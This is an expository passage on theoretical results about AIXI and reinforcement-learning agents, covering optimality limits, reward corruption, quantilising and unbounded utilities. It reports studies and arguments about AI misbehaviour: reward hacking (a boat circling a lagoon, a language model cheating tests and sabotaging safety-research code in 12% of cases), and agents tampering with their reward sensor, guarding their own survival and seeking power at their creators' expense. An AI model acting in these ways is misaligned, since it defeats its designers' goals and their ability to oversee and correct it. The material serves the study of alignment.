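Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments if its discount is computable. Suppose pressing "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second world could be identical up to that point, but after it, 29 presses of "down" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per cycle, unlocking this reward is worth about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for pressing "up" forever. The agent never discovers it because it has stopped trying long runs.

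The weak standard is attainable if the discount rate is fixed. Lattimore and Hutter's agent picks the first environment that fits its history from a list of all computable deterministic ones, then follows the best plan for it. In cycle k, it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of about log k random actions. With natural logarithms, this makes about 14 bursts in the first million cycles, or roughly 100 cycles of exploration. The bursts never stop and they get longer, so the agent eventually tries every finite sequence of actions.

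However, this can take a very long time. The bursts become long enough for 29 presses only after more than a trillion cycles, and then only about one in 500 million consists entirely of "down". Later bursts are longer and so have a better chance, but they also become increasingly rare. An agent that relied on them to find the hidden reward would typically need more than 10^10,000 cycles, even with unlimited computing power.

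The problem is harder for an agent that plans further ahead. Lattimore and Hutter examine one discount under which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, much as Hutter suggested people plan. An agent of age t then has to consider facts about its environment that take t cycles of exploration to uncover. Searching for them repeatedly would use up a fixed share of its life, so no deterministic agent can meet even the weak standard.

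No deterministic agent that a computer can run meets this standard under any discount, because an environment can again run a copy of the agent and reward the agent only when it acts differently from the copy. Lattimore and Hutter don't consider this a serious obstacle in practice, since the world isn't usually designed to defeat one particular agent, but they add that it could matter if the environment contains another learning agent. For smaller classes of environments, such as those with finitely many states and deterministic rules, a computer with a source of random numbers could run their agent.

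Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter expect that AIXI would meet the standard if it also explored the way their own agent does.

| Kind of optimality | What is known for all computable environments |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Every policy has it |
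| Highest Legg-Hutter intelligence | AIXI has it only on its own reference machine |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | No deterministic agent has it under a computable discount |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Possible under some discounts, but AIXI doesn't have it |

Even the attainable standard gives little protection against wrong behaviour. An agent that enters an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because no other policy could do better from inside it.

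### Would AIXI tamper with its reward?

An agent that explores enough will still behave badly if its reward doesn't measure what its designer wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions a program trained on a boat racing game. The program found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score while it lost every race. The score contained plenty of information about how to get more points, but it didn't measure success in the race.

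In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a flawed reward. They chose programming tasks whose tests the model could cheat, for instance by ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran, and gave it documents describing such tricks. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in other settings. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although it still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks. The experiment doesn't show how often models discover such tricks on their own, because the researchers supplied both the tricks and the vulnerable tasks.

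AIXI can settle on the wrong behaviour even if it understands its task, because it chooses actions only to maximise the rewards it receives. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 0.6 per cycle for keeping a floor clean. It could instead spend 100 cycles without reward rewiring its sensor, and then receive 1 per cycle. With 200 cycles left, cleaning earns 120 and tampering earns 100. With 1,000 cycles left, cleaning earns 600 and tampering earns 900. Tampering is better whenever more than 250 cycles remain, so planning further ahead makes the problem worse. Adding rewards for progress wouldn't help if it left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does.

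In his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter considered whether AIXI would interfere with its own reward channel. He thought it probably would not, because interfering was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, just as most people avoid hard drugs. Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reward is such an agent's only real goal, whatever task the designer rewards, so a sufficiently capable agent would take control of the channel.

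Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau reached a similar conclusion in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations and rewards before it receives them, and argued that an agent like AIXI would use it. They also argued that if the environment can damage the agent's code, then under reasonable conditions the agent behaves exactly as if its only task were to survive, because it can give itself the highest reward for as long as it exists.

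Hutter and his critics agree that AIXI would protect its own existence, but they disagree about whether tampering would endanger it. An example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* helps compare the two views. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives the reward. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the risky action is tampering, AIXI resists it, as Hutter expected. But if the risk is below one in three, tampering is the better choice.

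The critics' argument seems stronger, because a capable agent can reduce the risk before it tampers, for example by securing its power supply. Hutter's comparison with drugs also depends on drugs doing damage, and a rewired sensor need not damage the agent. *Value Under Ignorance*, which Hutter wrote with Cole Wyeth, is closer to the critics' view. It states that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it, and therefore examines agents with other goals. None of this proves what AIXI would do in a particular environment. On a dogmatic reference machine, for instance, it might never touch the sensor.

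### Can an agent find out which rewards are wrong?

One could try to build an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues study this in a model with a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which measures what the designer wants, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes. The model covers badly chosen rewards, faulty sensors and deliberate tampering. A corrupt state shows the same wrong reward every time, which makes the problem harder than random noise, which averages out if the agent visits a state often enough.

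The problem provably has no solution if every kind of reward corruption is possible. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one possible world, both rewards are correct, and in another, they are swapped. The robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both. Staying in the shower loses nothing in the first world and one unit of reward per cycle in the second, and staying in the kitchen does the reverse. If the robot divides its time equally, it loses an average of half a unit per cycle in each world.

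The general proof uses the same trick, pairing every world with one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the observed rewards stay the same. An agent's loss in a world is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for that world. Its losses in the two worlds always add up to the difference between the highest and lowest total true reward possible in either world, so it loses at least half of that difference in at least one of them. Any agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

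This result assumes that the observed reward may be unrelated to the true one. But Everitt and colleagues show that even a small amount of corruption can be enough. Suppose the agent can move freely between five rooms and stay in any of them, and knows that at most two show a wrong reward.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if all rooms are correct | True reward if rooms 1 and 5 are corrupt |
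|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximises the observed reward stays in room 5, as does one that tries to maximise the true reward but considers corruption unlikely. In the last column, both earn 0.2 when they could have earned 1. If the agent's prior made it trust room 4 most, one could construct a similar world in which rooms 1 and 4 were corrupt. With n rooms, the loss can be as high as 1 − 1/n per cycle, or 0.99 for a hundred rooms. Further visits don't help, because each room shows only its own reward.

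These are worst cases, and an agent would seldom end up in a corrupt state if such states were rare and scattered at random. But an agent that seeks the highest reward is especially likely to find the states where a fault has raised the reward, as the boat did in its lagoon.

### What must an agent assume to treat reward as evidence?

Dewey proposed an agent that considers many possible goals, gives each a probability based on what it has observed, and chooses the actions with the highest expected value across all of them. Such an agent has no reason to rewire its sensor as long as it knows that a rewired sensor provides no evidence about the goal. But someone has to supply the rule that connects observations with goals. If the rule were that a higher reading always means a better outcome, the agent would tamper with its sensor just as AIXI would.

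The rule also has to specify how often the evidence is wrong, and where. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 states have a true reward of 1, and another 10 show a 1 because of a fault but are really worth 0. A state that shows a 1 then has an expected true reward of 1/3. If another 50 states correctly show 0.9, the agent should choose one of those. An agent that knows these figures will do so, but it can't learn them from the observed rewards alone.

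Learning from people's behaviour instead of a reward doesn't automatically solve the problem. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches a person who knows the true reward and tries to infer that reward from the person's actions. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two states. In the second state, a fault in the agent's perception makes the person always seem to choose the action that leads back to that state. The agent can't tell whether the person prefers the second state or its own perception is faulty there, because both explanations predict exactly the same observations. If the agent considers a fault less likely, it stays in the second state forever, even if the person prefers the first.

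### Which further data solve the problem?

The agent can do better if it can learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. For example, an agent might face two rooms, at most one of which is corrupt. If each room shows only its own reward, 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be both 0, both 1, or 0 and 1 as shown. If each room instead shows the rewards of both, and both rooms show 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the agent can be sure these rewards are right, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt.

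Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can reach every state and each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe its reward from a place that is known to be free of corruption.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt places.

The second condition works by majority vote. If up to 10 places may be corrupt, 21 are enough, because at least 11 of them must show the correct value. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average loss per cycle can shrink to zero.

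| Source of information | Where the agent can learn a state's reward | Does this meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only in the state itself | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | In states a few steps away | Often not |
| Stories about what people value | Wherever it can hear a story | Plausibly, by majority vote |
| Careful evaluations by a supervisor | In a laboratory that is free of errors | Yes |

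The conditions fit faulty sensors well, since a sensor's errors usually depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. They fit human mistakes less well. If every story contains the same prejudice, or the supervisor misjudges a situation the same way each time, hearing the same error from 21 places is no better than hearing it from one. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors probably need different assumptions.

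Learning the true rewards can also take many cycles. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and its limit on the expected time is

$$4\,D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

cycles, where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and D is the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. With 10 states, 4 actions and D = 5, this is about 20 billion. An agent that planned its visits would need far fewer, but it would still have to make them.

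If no such data are available, the agent can limit the damage by optimising less. A quantilising agent, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that about 32 states have an observed reward of at least 0.968. The agent picks the corrupt state with a probability of about 3%, so its expected true reward is at least about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, the agents in the five-room example could lose almost all of the true reward.

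This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If the reward is so sparse that there is only one good state and one corrupt state that looks equally good, the agent chooses wrongly half the time. Ordinary random exploration isn't a substitute, because an agent that usually takes the action with the highest observed reward still spends most of its time in the corrupt state.

### What if the reward has no upper limit?

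All these comparisons assume that an expected reward exists. It does for AIXI, because each reward has an upper limit and the agent either has a limited lifetime or discounts later rewards. Without an upper limit, the sum that defines the expected reward can fail to converge, even if the agent's predictions are good.

The basic problem is that the rewards programs predict can rise at least as fast as the programs' weights fall. Suppose the first program has a weight of 1/2 and predicts a reward of 2, the second has 1/4 and predicts 4, the third has 1/8 and predicts 8, and so on. Each contributes 1 to the expected reward, so the total is infinite. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because all these rewards could come in the next cycle.

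It might seem that smaller weights for the later programs would solve this. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that they don't. Here utility is a number that measures how good an entire sequence of observations is, and it can include rewards as a special case. De Blanc makes these assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a lower limit for it.
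- Utility depends only on what the agent observes.
- A program can find observations that guarantee a utility above any given number.

The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs on a list prints. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because otherwise one of the programs on the list could print a number larger than its own output. For infinitely many n, de Blanc finds an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and provides a utility of at least B(n). The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so they can't fall as fast as B rises. Infinitely many of these environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the sum.

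If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. The agent then can't compare pressing the left button with pressing the right one, however much it has learned about them, because the environments that cause this problem are consistent with any history.

De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid the theorem. One is to consider fewer environments, which gives up universality. Another is to use a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its complexity K, every policy has a finite expected utility even though K has no upper limit. A third is to drop the assumption that utility depends only on what the agent observes, and let it depend on the world itself. De Blanc calls this assumption perhaps the most questionable in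 his paper, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. Without it, the theorem no longer applies, but the sum may still fail to converge.

The simplest solution is to use a bounded utility function. According to *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), which studies a similar setting, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. The more general agents in *Value Under Ignorance* also meet this condition. Their utility functions must be continuous, roughly meaning that events in the very distant future make almost no difference, and every such function is bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and observations.

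Harris finds a related problem in populations of self-designing programs. Average fitness can converge to its maximum while expected utility, here the programs' value to people, falls without limit. Suppose that after t generations, a fraction 2^(-t) of the programs is harmful, and each harmful program does 4^t units of damage. The harmful fraction shrinks toward zero, but the average damage across all programs doubles every generation. Harris proves that this can't happen if the average utility of programs with a given fitness is bounded and changes continuously with fitness. Expected utility then converges to the average utility of the fittest programs, which may still be low.
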